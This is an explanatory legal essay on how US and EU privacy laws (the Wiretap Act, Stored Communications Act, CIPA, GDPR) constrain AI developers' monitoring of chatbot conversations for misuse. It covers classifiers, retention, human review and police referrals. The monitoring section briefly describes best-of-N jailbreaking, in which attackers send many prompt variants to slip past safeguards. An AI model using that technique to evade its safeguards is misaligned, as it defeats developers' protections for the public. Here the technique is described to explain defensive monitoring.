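# Legal limits on AI developers monitoring user conversations for safety and misuse

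## How developers monitor conversations, and which laws apply

Companies that offer AI chatbots monitor conversations for misuse because some people try to use chatbots to plan attacks, commit fraud or break into computers. Misuse monitoring consists of scanning messages automatically, keeping logs, having staff read some of the messages, and responding to harmful use with a warning, a ban or occasionally a report to the police. To find harmful messages, a scanner also has to process harmless ones, including those about users' illnesses, debts and marriages.

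Several kinds of privacy law in the United States and the European Union limit how developers monitor conversations. Legislators wrote most of them with telephone calls, e-mail or customer databases in mind. Courts and regulators are still working out how these laws apply to conversations with a machine run by the same company that does the monitoring. How a law applies can depend on whether a program or a person read the message, and on whether the message was in transit or in storage at the time.

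### One message, stage by stage

In late September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Automated systems flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, Anthropic contacted the authorities, and police arrested her on a written-threats charge (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, 2026).

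Such a message is at first handled like any other. It travels to the developer's servers, the model processes it and writes an answer, and the company stores the exchange. No employee reads it, and the only purpose is to respond. One safeguard already operates at this stage, because developers train the model itself to refuse some requests, which it can do without a person or another system reviewing the message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence.

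Meanwhile, other programs, called classifiers, rate a message or conversation for signs of a defined kind of harm, such as threats or weapons-making. OpenAI runs classifiers together with reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. Only software handles the text at this point, but the company is now looking for risk in text that the user wrote to get a reply. The classifier produces a score or a flag, and the company can act on it at once by stopping the answer.

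The company then keeps the text, often with the score attached. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* took effect on 9 June 2026 for certain business customers using its strongest models. These terms explain that Anthropic keeps the text because some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Software would miss this pattern if it examined each message alone and then discarded it. With the messages stored, software can analyze them together without anyone reading them.

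When software flags a conversation for closer attention, a person reviews it. At OpenAI, trained staff look at the flagged text, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can pick up a signal without capturing what the user meant. The staff then dismiss the flag, enforce the rules or escalate the case for deeper investigation. Under its June 2026 terms, Anthropic allows only a small set of approved reviewers to read flagged conversations and records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

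Most cases are resolved directly between the company and the user. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a blocked answer as the typical response, with bans reserved for egregious behaviour. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (its page on transparency and content moderation, updated on 29 July 2026) gives a fuller list, which includes limits on sharing content and a way to appeal.

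In a police referral, a developer reports a user to the authorities on its own initiative. OpenAI does this when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and may do so even if the user has not specified a target, means and time. The police then hold some or all of the conversation, perhaps with account details. If prosecutors use the conversation as evidence, the purpose of its use changes again, from preventing harm to punishing it.

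In another case, OpenAI suspended an account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Cheon and colleagues point out that the conversations had already been detected and reviewed by humans, so whether the police were told depended on the company's threshold for referral.

### What four developers publish

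Developers describe their practices in privacy policies, help pages and safety notices, which they revise often. OpenAI's main documents on retention are its *US privacy policy* (version of 18 May 2026) and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a help page current in November 2026. Anthropic gives its retention periods for consumers in *How long do you store my data?*, an undated page current in July 2026. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* is dated 13 October 2026, and Google updated an accompanying set of answers on 26 October. Cheon and colleagues quote Meta's terms of service, in effect since 1 January 2025, and its separate AI terms, in effect since 13 May 2026. They examine police referral and do not compare retention periods.

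| Developer | What it looks for | Who may read conversations | How long it keeps ordinary conversations | How long it keeps flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Threats, violence, weapons development, other illegal activity, attempts to get round safeguards | Trained staff, after a flag | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer if OpenAI bans the content or the account, with no stated limit |
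| Anthropic | Harmful content and breaches of its usage policy | Staff, after a flag | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Google | Fraud, abuse, security risks, breaches of its prohibited-use policy | Trained reviewers, including those of outside contractors | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; temporary chats 72 hours | Up to 3 years for any chat that a reviewer has read |
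| Meta, as quoted by Cheon and colleagues | Misuse of its products and harmful conduct towards others | Automated systems or people | Not compared | Not compared |

Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation much longer than an ordinary one. A Claude user who deletes an ordinary chat can expect Anthropic to remove it from storage within 30 days. If automated systems flagged the chat, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the score the systems gave it for seven. The company may therefore hold a score suggesting the conversation was harmful for as long as five years after deleting the text needed to check it.

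Google's three-year retention period covers every chat that a human reviewer has read, whether for safety or for quality, and not only flagged chats. It applies even if the user deletes the chat. Users can turn off the Keep activity setting to stop the review of future chats for product improvement, but Google still uses those chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public.

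The published terms are a poorer guide to police referrals. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six US companies and found that only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent threats of violence against others. But OpenAI's privacy policy of 10 September 2026 also allows sharing data with governments to protect rights and property, and the company does not state whether that policy or the narrower April notice prevails. None of the six companies disclosed which facts decide whether it makes a referral. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that internal rules may be more exact, but users cannot see them.

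### Other uses of the same text

Developers use conversations for more than detecting misuse. OpenAI's US policy of May 2026 lists preventing misuse as a separate purpose, alongside improving its models and, for users on the Free and Go plans, personalising the advertisements they see. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* states that the company does not share chat content for marketing or advertising. That promise covers sharing the text with others but does not cover OpenAI's own use of it. Google goes further and states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads. Its reviewers read a subset of chats to judge whether the answers were inaccurate or of low quality, and they write better answers for the models to learn from.

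The law treats these purposes differently. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, dated 4 June 2026, the company relies on its contract with the user to answer prompts and on its legitimate interests to train models. To prevent misuse, it relies on a legal obligation or, where it has none, on its legitimate interests. Purpose can also affect the outcome of American eavesdropping cases, because some judges ask whether a company was able to use a conversation for its own ends. A developer that scans for bomb-making instructions and discards everything else can defend its monitoring more easily than one that analyzes the same text for advertising.

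These categories overlap. Anthropic lets users opt out of training, but a clause from its privacy policy, reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, allows the company to use flagged conversations to improve its models even after an opt-out. The clause covers improvements that help it detect harmful content, enforce its policies or advance AI safety research. The earlier wording of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* tied this exception to detecting breaches of the usage policy and enforcing it, including by training models for the company's Trust and Safety team. A conversation flagged as suspected misuse can therefore be used later for research or training. A regulator could fairly ask whether that later use still counts as safety work.

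### First-party services and business deployments

The Florida woman knew that she was writing to Claude. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are first-party services when people use them on the developer's own website or app, where the developer offers the chatbot under its own name and terms. In a business deployment, another company builds the model into its own product, usually through a programming interface (API). A customer who asks a bank's assistant about a mortgage may see only the bank's name, while the bank sends the text to OpenAI or Anthropic. The customer may not have seen the developer's terms, or may not know that the developer is involved.

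Developers handle API traffic under separate rules. OpenAI covers API content in its contracts with business customers, not in its consumer privacy policies. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, current in November 2026, the company does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. By default, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Some customers obtain zero data retention, under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs after answering. Anthropic withdrew that option for its strongest models in June 2026 and restored it for eligible customers in September (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

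Sometimes a fourth party is involved. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and runs its own classifiers on the traffic. The March 2025 version of Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes how the company rates prompts and outputs by severity and uses those ratings to look for recurring patterns of abuse.

Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how data are used, and the processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the controller for ChatGPT users in the European Economic Area. In a business deployment, the business is usually the controller and the developer its processor. These roles are harder to apply when the developer scans the business's traffic to enforce its own usage policy, because it is then pursuing a purpose of its own.

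### Four bodies of law

The Wiretap Act (18 U.S.C. §§ 2510–2523) is the US federal law against intercepting communications. Congress passed it in 1968 for telephone and spoken conversations and extended it to electronic messages in 1986. Intercepting means using a device to acquire the contents of a communication, which include any information about its substance or meaning. Most courts apply the Act only when someone acquires text during transmission, so it mainly affects classifiers that score messages as they arrive, and much less employees who read logs later. Interception is a crime, and victims can also sue for at least $10,000 in statutory damages. The Act has exceptions for parties to a conversation, for consent and for a provider's ordinary business. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) concludes that federal law generally leaves companies enough room to monitor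 their services, but notes that lawyers often question whether a privacy policy is enough to establish consent.

The Stored Communications Act (SCA, 18 U.S.C. §§ 2701–2713) applies once a message is in storage. It forbids unauthorised access to stored communications and restricts what a provider may disclose. Because the company that runs a service can authorise access to its own storage, the SCA rarely stops a developer's staff from reading logs. But a provider that serves the public may not disclose the contents of communications outside the company except in listed situations, including when the user consents, when the provider needs to protect its own rights or property, and in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. The Act permits disclosure in such an emergency but does not require it. These rules apply to a chatbot only if it is one of the two kinds of service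 that the SCA covers: an electronic communication service, which lets users send or receive messages, or a remote computing service, which offers the public storage or processing. Cheon and colleagues use the emergency rule as a benchmark for police referrals but do not resolve whether the SCA covers chatbots.

The federal Wiretap Act requires only one party to a conversation to consent, but about a dozen states require everyone's consent. Of these state laws, plaintiffs use the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 (CIPA) most against technology companies. It prohibits reading a message in transit or recording a confidential conversation without the consent of all parties, and it also covers a business that helps an outsider read messages this way. Individuals can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving a loss. Companies take even doubtful CIPA claims seriously because a class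 of 10,000 people with one violation each would be claiming $50 million.

The GDPR requires a legal basis for every operation on personal data, whether a person or a machine carries it out. Because it is not an eavesdropping law, it does not exempt a company for being a party to the conversation, and it applies to text both in transit and in storage. The legal basis for misuse monitoring is usually legitimate interest, which requires that the purpose is lawful, the processing is necessary, and the interests and rights of the person concerned do not outweigh the company's interest. People can object to processing on this basis, and the company must then show compelling grounds to continue. It must also collect no more data than the purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary. National regulators do most of the enforcement and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of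 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What an early court ruling establishes

Many of the American decisions on chat software and these statutes are rulings on a motion to dismiss, which a defendant files at the start of a lawsuit to argue that the plaintiff has no case even if every fact in the complaint is true. The judge therefore assumes those facts and decides only whether they add up to a plausible violation. For example, if a complaint alleges that a developer copies a bank's customer chats into its training data, the court assumes that it does. If the developer loses the motion, the plaintiff can demand documents and look for proof, but the court has not yet found that the copying took place or that the developer broke the law.

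Judges often dismiss a complaint because it lacks detail and let the plaintiff file a better one, so a dismissal does not necessarily mean the practice is legal. Most of these rulings also come from trial courts, whose reading of a statute does not bind other judges. Many cases settle before the evidence is tested.

### Five views

Lawyers, regulators and campaigners take five broad positions on monitoring by developers. The most permissive group argues that a developer may scan and read what people send because it is both a party to the conversation and the operator of the service. A second group sees the developer as a potential eavesdropper, especially in business deployments, where users believe they are talking to someone else and never agreed to the developer's presence. A third group, closest to European law, accepts safety as a legitimate purpose but wants the developer to show that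 each scan, log and retention period is necessary and proportionate to the harm it is meant to prevent. A fourth group argues that a company able to see an attack coming should be legally required, not just allowed, to look for it and report it. A fifth group compares the chatbot to a doctor or lawyer and would keep both staff and police from seeing what people confide to it, with few, narrow exceptions.

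## The view that developers may monitor their own services

The most permissive view of monitoring is that a developer may check conversations for misuse much as an e-mail provider checks messages for spam and viruses. Users expect the developer to receive their messages, because it could not answer them otherwise. The developer also runs the service, produces the answers and stores the text on its own computers, so on this view it is not wiretapping anyone.

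De Mello Barreto, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, also gives a practical reason for monitoring. People have found ways around the refusals trained into models, so developers also have to notice when someone is trying to do this and stop them from trying again. But De Mello Barreto lists the federal exceptions only briefly and does not apply each of them to a chatbot. The detailed arguments come from companies sued for scanning e-mails and phone calls, and judges have accepted some of those arguments.

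Suppose a user of a developer's own chatbot asks for help with building a bomb. A classifier scans the message as it arrives and flags it. The company stores the conversation, and an hour later an employee reads it. The scan in transit raises a question under the Wiretap Act, and the employee's reading of the stored text mainly raises one under the Stored Communications Act (SCA). The developer needs only one applicable exception for each step.

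### Being a party to the conversation

Section 2511 of the U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), lets a private person intercept a message if "such person is a party to the communication" or if one of the parties has consented beforehand. A party is anyone who takes part in the conversation, even if the sender did not intend to reach that person. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois traced this rule to *United States v. Pasha*, a 1964 case in which a police officer answered a telephone and posed as the person the caller wanted. The officer was a party, and Congress referred to the case when it wrote the current exception.

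The developer in the bomb example has a stronger claim to be a party to the conversation than the police officer, because the user chose to write to its chatbot and no other company took part. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Wiretap Act describe a person as an individual or an organisation such as a corporation, which leaves out software. If the program the user was talking to cannot be a party, the obvious candidate is the company that runs it and answers through it. A company is also a single legal person, so its classifiers and safety staff act for the same party as the model.

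California requires the consent of everyone in a conversation, but its courts also recognise that a company cannot eavesdrop on its own conversations. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this rule to CIPA in *Thomas v. Papa John's*. It ruled for the pizza chain, which had been sued over software that recorded what visitors did on its website. The party exception is therefore the developer's best defence for first-party services under both federal and Californian law.

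This view is much weaker when the developer supplies the technology for another company's product. Judges disagree about whether a firm in that position is a party to the conversation, and *Lisota* cites rulings on each side. In a case about the browser inside TikTok's app, the court compared the browser's operator to a phone company, which carries a call without joining it. In a case against the clothing chain American Eagle, a court held that a vendor was not an eavesdropper when its software collected and stored a client's data for the client to analyze. When a customer asks a bank's assistant about a mortgage, the bank may be the only other party to the conversation. The developer would then need either the bank's consent or a different exception, and under CIPA the bank's consent would not be enough.

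Even a party loses the exception if it intercepts a message "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tort is a civil wrong such as defamation or invasion of privacy. Until 1986 this limit also covered interception for "any other injurious act". The U.S. *Senate Report 99-541* (1986) explains why Congress removed those words. A woman had sued the American Broadcasting Company after a journalist recorded her conversations, arguing that the network's purpose was to embarrass her. The senators worried that such suits would deter honest reporting, since many true stories embarrass someone. A user therefore cannot defeat the exception merely because learning of a scan upset them.

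Plaintiffs have argued that monitoring can itself count as the criminal purpose, so this limit could matter even to a company that scans for bomb-making requests to prevent a crime. In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, a California case about an AI notetaker that meeting participants cannot see, the plaintiffs allege that the company recorded people without consent and so violated CIPA. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs use this alleged violation, together with others, to argue that the federal exception does not apply.

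This argument is close to circular. If it succeeded, a recording that one party had approved would break federal law whenever it broke a state law requiring everyone's approval, and the federal one-party rule would have little force in those states. Bleicher and Landis say the limit applies to an independent crime or tort, meaning one separate from the recording. A plaintiff would then have to show that the developer scanned messages in order to commit some further wrong, such as selling details of users' illnesses in breach of a health-privacy law. Scanning only for misuse involves no such plan. Plaintiffs have a stronger argument against a developer that also runs the same text through an advertising system.

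### The ordinary course of business

When the ordinary-course exception applies, the company has not legally intercepted anything. Interception requires a device, and the *Definitions* exclude equipment that a provider of a wire or electronic communication service uses "in the ordinary course of its business". Courts have not settled whether an AI developer is such a provider. If it is, the argument depends on what counts as "ordinary".

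On the broader of two competing readings, a provider may do whatever serves its legitimate business purposes. Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal took this approach in 2013, in a case about Google's decision to combine its data about each user from Gmail, YouTube, Maps and other services into one profile. He reasoned that Congress, by writing "business" and not "delivery", meant to protect a provider's customary and routine practices. The narrower reading requires a link, or nexus, between the need to intercept and the provider's ability to deliver its service.

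The narrow reading comes from *In re Google* (2013), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs said that Google read e-mails in transit to target advertisements and build user profiles. Google answered that this was part of its ordinary business. Judge Lucy Koh agreed that the scanning served Google's business interests, but held that the word "ordinary" had to exclude some business practices, because otherwise Congress would have had no need to include it. She read the exception as protecting only interception that helped to provide the e-mail service or was incidental to providing it.

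Two earlier appeals, both won by internet providers, illustrate what "incidental" meant to Koh. In one, EarthLink kept receiving mail for an account it had closed because it had no way to bounce it back. In the other, Embarq let an advertising company called NebuAd analyze its customers' traffic, but Embarq itself saw only what any internet provider sees when it carries data. Koh thought Google resembled NebuAd, which had settled before the appeal court could rule on its conduct.

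A year later, in *Campbell v. Facebook*, Chief Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the same court applied the nexus test to Facebook's alleged scanning of private messages for advertising and found no nexus either. When a new plaintiff sued over Gmail, Google conceded that its scanning failed the nexus test and asked Koh to abandon the test. Koh refused in *Matera v. Google Inc.* (2016). By then Google had stopped scanning school and university e-mails for advertising but still ran those accounts, which Koh took as a sign that e-mail could work without such scanning.

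All three rulings came on motions to dismiss, so none decided that Google or Facebook had broken the law. In the first Gmail case, Koh later refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class because consent differed from user to user, and they dropped their individual claims. The rulings' reasoning has nevertheless become the usual starting point for lawsuits about scanning.

### *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*

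Megan Lisota was a patient of Tru Family Dental, a chain of dental clinics. Heartland Dental did administrative work for the chain, including answering calls after hours and when the clinics were busy, on a phone system it had bought from RingCentral. RingCentral's software transcribed calls live, summarized them and analyzed the speakers' tone to gauge their emotions. Heartland used the results to sort callers and to notice when a patient had hung up without booking an appointment, in which case its agents typically called back within ten minutes. Over two years, Lisota phoned several times, gave her name and asked about appointments. She sued Heartland and RingCentral under the federal Wiretap Act, alleging that she had not known about the software or agreed to it.

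Judge Lindsay Jenkins first had to decide whether Lisota had suffered the kind of harm that lets a person sue in federal court. She did not accept that RingCentral had made Lisota's affairs public, and compared the company to a firm that posts letters for another company. But she found that an unannounced listener resembles an intrusion on private life, a wrong that American courts have long recognised, and that this was enough for Lisota to sue. Other plaintiffs have failed to show such harm. In July 2026 a court dismissed *Thele v. Google*, about Gemini's access to Gmail and other services, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed. A chatbot user might have the same difficulty if a classifier scored their harmless message but did not flag it.

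Lisota asked for the narrow test for the ordinary-course exception, and the companies asked for the broad one. Jenkins held that the companies won under either. Lisota argued that nobody needs AI analysis to make or receive a phone call. But RingCentral sold more than phone calls, as was clear from her complaint, where she quoted advertisements for an "AI-powered business communications platform" with live transcripts, summaries and analysis of tone. RingCentral could not provide those features without listening in real time, so the listening had the necessary link to the service.

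Lisota also objected that RingCentral used the calls to improve AI products for its other customers. Jenkins called this use, "at minimum", incidental to the service, because the company processed the data to maintain and improve what it sold. She distinguished the Gmail cases, where Google's best argument was that advertising paid for e-mail. Money for a service can come from any source, whereas training on calls directly affects the product.

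This part of the decision is generous to developers, since nearly any use of a conversation could improve some product, and an appeals court might not follow it. Jenkins may have meant to include only training that improves the phone service, but Lisota had complained about products for other customers, and the ruling does not distinguish the two in any detail.

The party exception was harder to apply, and Jenkins left it partly open. If Heartland's own staff had answered, Heartland was a party and could consent to the software. If the clinic's staff had answered, someone would have to show that the clinic had authorised Heartland to consent on its behalf, a point neither side had argued.

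The decision depended on what RingCentral sold, and Lisota had brought no claim under state law. It is therefore narrower than the general answer for AI call centres that Covington's *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (2026) presents it as. Holland & Knight (2026) contrast it with Californian rulings that let plaintiffs proceed under CIPA against companies that analyse calls with AI.

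### Whether a company can define its own exemption

One objection to *Lisota* is that it seems to let a company gain the exemption by relabeling its service. A phone company that listens to its customers' calls would normally be breaking the law. If it first renamed itself an "AI-powered communications platform", listening would become part of the product and would be exempt. Hamilton had warned in *Campbell*, as quoted in *Matera*, that a provider cannot adopt "any revenue-generating practice" and call it ordinary by its own standard. Otherwise, each company could in effect decide whether the Wiretap Act applied to it.

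Lisota filed an amended complaint on 3 February 2026. JD Supra's *When AI Answers the Phone* reports that she now alleged the AI tools were a separate, optional product, so RingCentral could run its phones without them. She also argued that the companies' reading would remove any limiting principle. Jenkins dismissed the case again on 24 July. Busch's *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO* reports that the ruling accepts that a limit exists but places the facts "well within" it. Becker's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental* reports that this dismissal was with prejudice, so Lisota cannot bring the same claim again.

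The January opinion gives some idea of the limit. A company has to show that it really provides the feature it gives as its reason for listening, and that the listening supplies or maintains that feature. Earning money from the conversation in another part of the business does not qualify. A chatbot company could not escape *Campbell* by marketing its product as an "ad-supported AI assistant", because the advertisements would still only pay for the assistant. But a company that sold "personalised shopping advice" and mined every conversation for things to recommend would be harder to stop. The objection therefore succeeds in part, since under *Lisota* a company cannot exempt monitoring that only funds its product, but has considerable freedom to add features that depend on monitoring.

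### Whether misuse scanning resembles advertising or spam filtering

Neither the Gmail rulings nor *Lisota* concerned a misuse classifier, so any comparison rests on their reasoning. The Gmail case is a useful precedent for the developer because the plaintiffs challenged only Google's scanning of their mail for profiles and advertisements. They noted that Gmail had always had separate processes for spam filtering and virus protection. A classifier that looks for bomb-making requests is much more like a virus filter than an advertising system, because it determines how the service should respond to a message and the company earns nothing from the message's contents.

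Some older telephone cases also support this view. *In re Google* discusses an alarm company that recorded all its calls, partly so that its staff would report events quickly to the emergency services and the police could rely on the recordings, and a newspaper that monitored calls because angry customers had been abusive to its staff. Courts accepted both practices as ordinary. These rulings applied a related exception for businesses that use a phone service, but Koh cited them as examples of the narrow reading, so safety and abuse can count as business reasons for monitoring even under the test that Google failed.

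A plaintiff would have two good replies. The first is that a chatbot can answer questions without a classifier. E-mail also works without spam filters, and the nexus test can be met even if a service would work without the scan. But spam makes e-mail worse for all users, whereas one user's question about bombs doesn't affect other users' chats. The developer would have to argue that it is selling, in part, a model that does not help people commit murder. Business customers and parents presumably want that, and developers advertise it.

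The plaintiff could also reply that Heartland bought RingCentral's software because it wanted transcripts and summaries, whereas chatbot users do not ask for a classifier, and those who intend misuse would prefer not to have one. But the people who phoned the dentist had not asked for analysis either, and Jenkins still looked at the product that RingCentral sold. On balance, misuse scanning is probably permitted even under the narrow test, as long as the company uses the results to run the service safely. A classifier score that the company also used to choose advertisements would be harder to defend.

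The employee who reads the flagged conversation has less freedom than the software. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co.*, which Koh also discusses, an employer overheard an employee discuss a job interview on a personal call. The court held that a supervisor may listen long enough to find out whether a call is personal, but must then stop, even if the rest would interest the employer. By analogy, an employee who sees that the "bomb" is a prop for a school play should close the file, even if the user goes on to discuss something else the company would like to know.

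A developer can also lose the exception by breaking its own promises. Koh's second reason for letting the Gmail case continue was that Google had allegedly violated its own privacy policies and agreements. It is hard to call a practice the ordinary course of business when the company has told its customers that it does something else. A developer that monitors more widely than its published account describes would face the same problem.

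### Protecting the provider's rights and property

Another exception lets people who work for a communications provider intercept and use messages in the normal course of their employment, while doing something that is "a necessary incident" to providing the service or to "the protection of the rights or property of the provider". Phone companies have traditionally relied on it to catch callers who cheated the billing system. If an AI developer counts as a provider, it could use the exception to look for people who open accounts with stolen cards, flood its systems with attacks on the safeguards, or try to copy its model.

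The request for a bomb fits the wiretap exception less well because it endangers strangers, not the provider. A developer could reply that it has a contractual right to enforce its usage policy, and that victims might sue it if it ignored the request. This argument has some merit, but a company can put almost any rule in its terms. If enforcing them always counted as protecting its "rights", the company could again write its own exemption. Congress also knew how to provide for danger to other people, as it did in the SCA's emergency rule, but the wiretap exception mentions only the provider's rights and property.

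A nearby provision supports this cautious reading. It lets a provider record the fact that someone started or completed a communication, in order to protect itself or its users from "fraudulent, unlawful or abusive use" of the service. A developer could, for example, log that one account had sent 900 messages overnight. The provision does not mention the contents of those messages, so Congress's express permission to guard users against abuse covers only a record of traffic.

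The exception for rights and property also limits random monitoring. A provider of "wire communication service to the public" may not use "service observing or random monitoring except for mechanical or service quality control checks". The statute defines a wire communication as one that contains the human voice at some point, and the Senate report confirms that Congress meant to leave out electronic messages. The senators explained that computers may need to monitor a stream of data to manage it, and that this does not involve people listening in on conversations. If the limit did cover electronic messages, it could be a problem for AI developers, whose classifiers check everyone's messages without any suspicion.

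Koh appears to have missed the distinction. *In re Google* describes the limit as one on electronic communication providers and uses it to support the narrow reading of "ordinary course". The statute's wording and the Senate's explanation are both evidence against that description, so the limit very probably does not apply to typed chats. Koh's wider argument still holds, because the exception for rights and property would be largely pointless if "ordinary course" covered every business purpose.

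The limit on random monitoring may apply to voice chats, because they contain the user's human voice even though the chatbot answers with a synthetic one. The senators understood random monitoring to mean people listening to calls, so a classifier that processes speech would probably fall outside the limit, but an employee who listened live to randomly chosen conversations might not. In 2001 Congress removed stored recordings from the definition of a wire communication, so an employee who plays back a saved and flagged voice chat should also be outside the limit.

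### The cybersecurity monitoring authority of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created a broader authority to monitor for attacks on computers. It lets a private company monitor its own information systems, including the data stored on or passing through them, regardless of other laws. The monitoring must have a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting an information system or its data from a cybersecurity threat or security vulnerability.

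This would cover a developer that scans for users trying to break into its servers. It might also cover scanning for people who want the chatbot to write malicious code to use against someone else, since the definition does not specify whose system must be protected. A request for bomb-making instructions does not threaten a computer, so the authority would not help in the example.

This authority is also a precarious basis for a permanent programme. It lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it in November for less than three months, then early in 2026 extended it to 30 September of that year. Developers can rely on it for monitoring after that date only if Congress extends it again.

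### Reading what the company has stored

The conversation about the bomb is already in storage when the employee opens it, which makes the developer's position stronger. Section 2701(c)(1) exempts conduct authorised "by the person or entity providing a wire or electronic communications service" from the SCA's ban on unauthorised access. In *Fraser v. Nationwide*, a federal appeals court held in 2003 that this exemption covered an insurance company's search of an agent's e-mail on the company's own system.

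Unlike the wiretap exceptions, this exception requires no link to the service, no threat to the company and no particular purpose. A broken promise to users also matters less once the text is in storage. A footnote in *In re Google* describes a case in which users claimed that Google had "intercepted" information it already possessed by using it in ways its privacy policy did not permit. The court dismissed the wiretapping claim because nobody could cite any authority for that theory, though the users might still have sued for breach of contract.

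Federal law gives developers a reason to analyze conversations after storing them, because a classifier that runs an hour after a chat ends is much easier to defend than one that scans each message as it arrives. Anthropic's search for attacks spread over many requests works this way. Later analysis cannot stop an answer from reaching the user, so a developer that wants to block bomb instructions has to scan during the conversation and rely on being a party to it.

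Section 2701(c)(1) protects only access that the company has authorised. It does not cover an employee who breaks the company's rules by looking up a former partner's chats out of curiosity.

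## The view that a developer can be an eavesdropper

Someone who phones a pizza shop or asks a bank's assistant about a mortgage may never learn that an AI company received every word. Plaintiffs argue that such a vendor is an eavesdropper, even if the business invited it and even if it does nothing harmful with what it hears.

Their argument starts from how people decide what to say. A customer who tells her bank about a missed payment knows the bank, has a contract with it and can complain or leave. She cannot weigh the risk of telling a developer whose name she has never seen. The developer may promise the bank that it will use her words only to answer her, but they can change those terms without asking her. When Anthropic withdrew zero data retention from some businesses and later restored it, those businesses' customers had no say in either decision. A rule based only on who was listening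 protects her at the moment she speaks, whereas one based on what the listener did with the conversation requires her to prove something that only the listener knows.

The federal Wiretap Act gives a bank's customer little help, because the bank's consent is usually enough to make the monitoring lawful. RingCentral won *Lisota* under the Act's exception for communications providers. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), however, requires consent from everyone in the conversation. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, expect future lawsuits to be concentrated where plaintiffs can sue under a state law like CIPA.

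### What CIPA prohibits

Courts divide the main provision, a single sentence reproduced in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 631*, into four clauses. The first covers anyone who intentionally taps a telephone or telegraph line or instrument. The second covers anyone who, without the consent of all parties, "reads, or attempts to read, or to learn the contents or meaning" of a message in transit. The third covers anyone who uses or passes on, "in any manner, or for any purpose", information obtained by violating either of the first two. The fourth covers anyone who aids, employs or conspires with the eavesdropper.

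Most claims against AI vendors rely on the second clause. The fourth clause also puts the vendor's client at risk, since a bank that hires a developer to answer its customers could be liable for employing an eavesdropper.

Two other sections deal with recording. Section 632 forbids using a device to record or eavesdrop on a confidential communication without everyone's consent (Public.Law, *Penal Code section 632*). According to the California Supreme Court, a conversation is confidential if one of the parties reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. Section 632.7 covers calls on cellular and cordless phones and applies to anyone who "intercepts or receives and intentionally records" them (Counsel Stack, *California § 632.7*). Under this section, the plaintiff does not have to show that the call was confidential, which *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley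 and Lewis, 2026) calls a significantly lower threshold. The word "receives" also brings in the parties to a call. The California Supreme Court held in *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021) that section 632.7 binds them as well as outsiders, so a company that records mobile calls cannot defend itself under that section by proving that it was a party.

All three sections are criminal offences. A first violation of section 631 can bring a fine of up to $2,500 or a jail term. Victims can also sue for three times their actual losses if that comes to more than $5,000 per violation, according to the law firm David P. Shapiro Law.

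### Tape recorder or second listener

Section 631 does not say who counts as an outsider. Judges have worked that out mainly from two California cases about phone calls. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own call and later played the tape to others. The court found no violation, because a person always knows that the other party is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen in on her call with her ex-husband without his knowledge. The California Supreme Court let the ex-husband sue. It distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from sending it live to "an unannounced second auditor", which it said could be a person or a mechanical device.

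The bank sees the AI vendor's product as equipment it rents to handle its own calls, much like the tape recorder in *Rogers*, but a customer who knew about the vendor would see a second company listening to the call at the bank's request, much like the listener in *Ribas*.

*Graham v. Noom* (2021) is the leading case for treating a software vendor as its customer's tool. Noom, which runs a weight-loss programme, used FullStory's software to replay visitors' keystrokes, mouse clicks and scrolling on its website. FullStory captured the data, stored it on its own servers and let Noom analyze it. Nobody alleged that FullStory used the data itself, so the court considered it an extension of Noom. Under this extension test, a vendor is an outsider only if it uses the conversation for its own purposes.

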